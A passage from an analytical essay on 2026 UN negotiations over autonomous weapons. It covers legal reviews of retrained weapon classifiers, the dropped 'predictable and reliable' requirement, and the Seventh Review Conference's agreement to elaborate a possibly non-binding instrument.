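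The United States offered a narrower version, which would call for a review only if a modification could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Suppose engineers retrain the munition's classifier to recognise a new launcher. Under the chair's draft, the change would need a review if it had a substantial impact on how the munition identifies targets. Under the American version, somebody would first have to judge whether retraining could have changed where the munition may lawfully operate. They could hardly do so without new tests, so the narrower rule might save less work than it appears.

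The group also disagreed about what a state must know about a weapon. The chair's draft called for systems to be predictable and reliable, and for their behaviour to be traceable and explainable. Pakistan argued that people cannot judge a weapon's effects in advance unless the weapon is predictable, or investigate an attack afterwards unless the weapon's behaviour is traceable and explainable. Russia had already objected that the meaning of these concepts was unclear. Türkiye, Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or a similar qualifier, and Türkiye pointed out that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems.

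The objection to absolute predictability is sound, as Hagström's remarks in 2018 suggest, but negotiators could have met it by qualifying the requirement instead of dropping it. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report based on anonymous sources that American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable and reliable" deleted during the last 15 hours of negotiation. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which attributes the story to The Washington Post, they also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

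When In den Bosch presented the final report a week later, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". The United States had proposed similar wording during the session. A reviewer can still treat unpredictability as a reason to reject or restrict a weapon, but cannot cite an agreed text that explicitly requires predictability.

Before the group adopted the text, the chair also recorded how states should read the text's description of an autonomous weapon, and this reading affects which weapons the paragraph on reviews covers. The description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system meets the description if people specify only a class of targets and the system selects which members to attack. The air-defence munition would therefore count, even if its manufacturer sold it mainly for use under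 an operator's control.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the parties endorse its text at the Seventh Review Conference and agree on how to continue. In August the ICRC, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), had described the conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

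The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority of states at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on the last day, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, delegates had changed the word to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions.

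The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The expert group's mandate of December 2021, which the United Nations (2022) reproduces, was already to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later the parties have agreed to work on an instrument instead of measures, but the consensus rule still lets any one of them prevent it from becoming binding.

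That choice matters a great deal for legal reviews. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review their weapons whatever the new instrument contains. A binding protocol with a review clause could impose a similar duty on the United States, Israel or Türkiye if they joined it, and the argument about customary law would then matter far less for them. If the instrument is only a declaration, the word "must" in it will place no more obligation on Türkiye than the Turkish delegate described in September.
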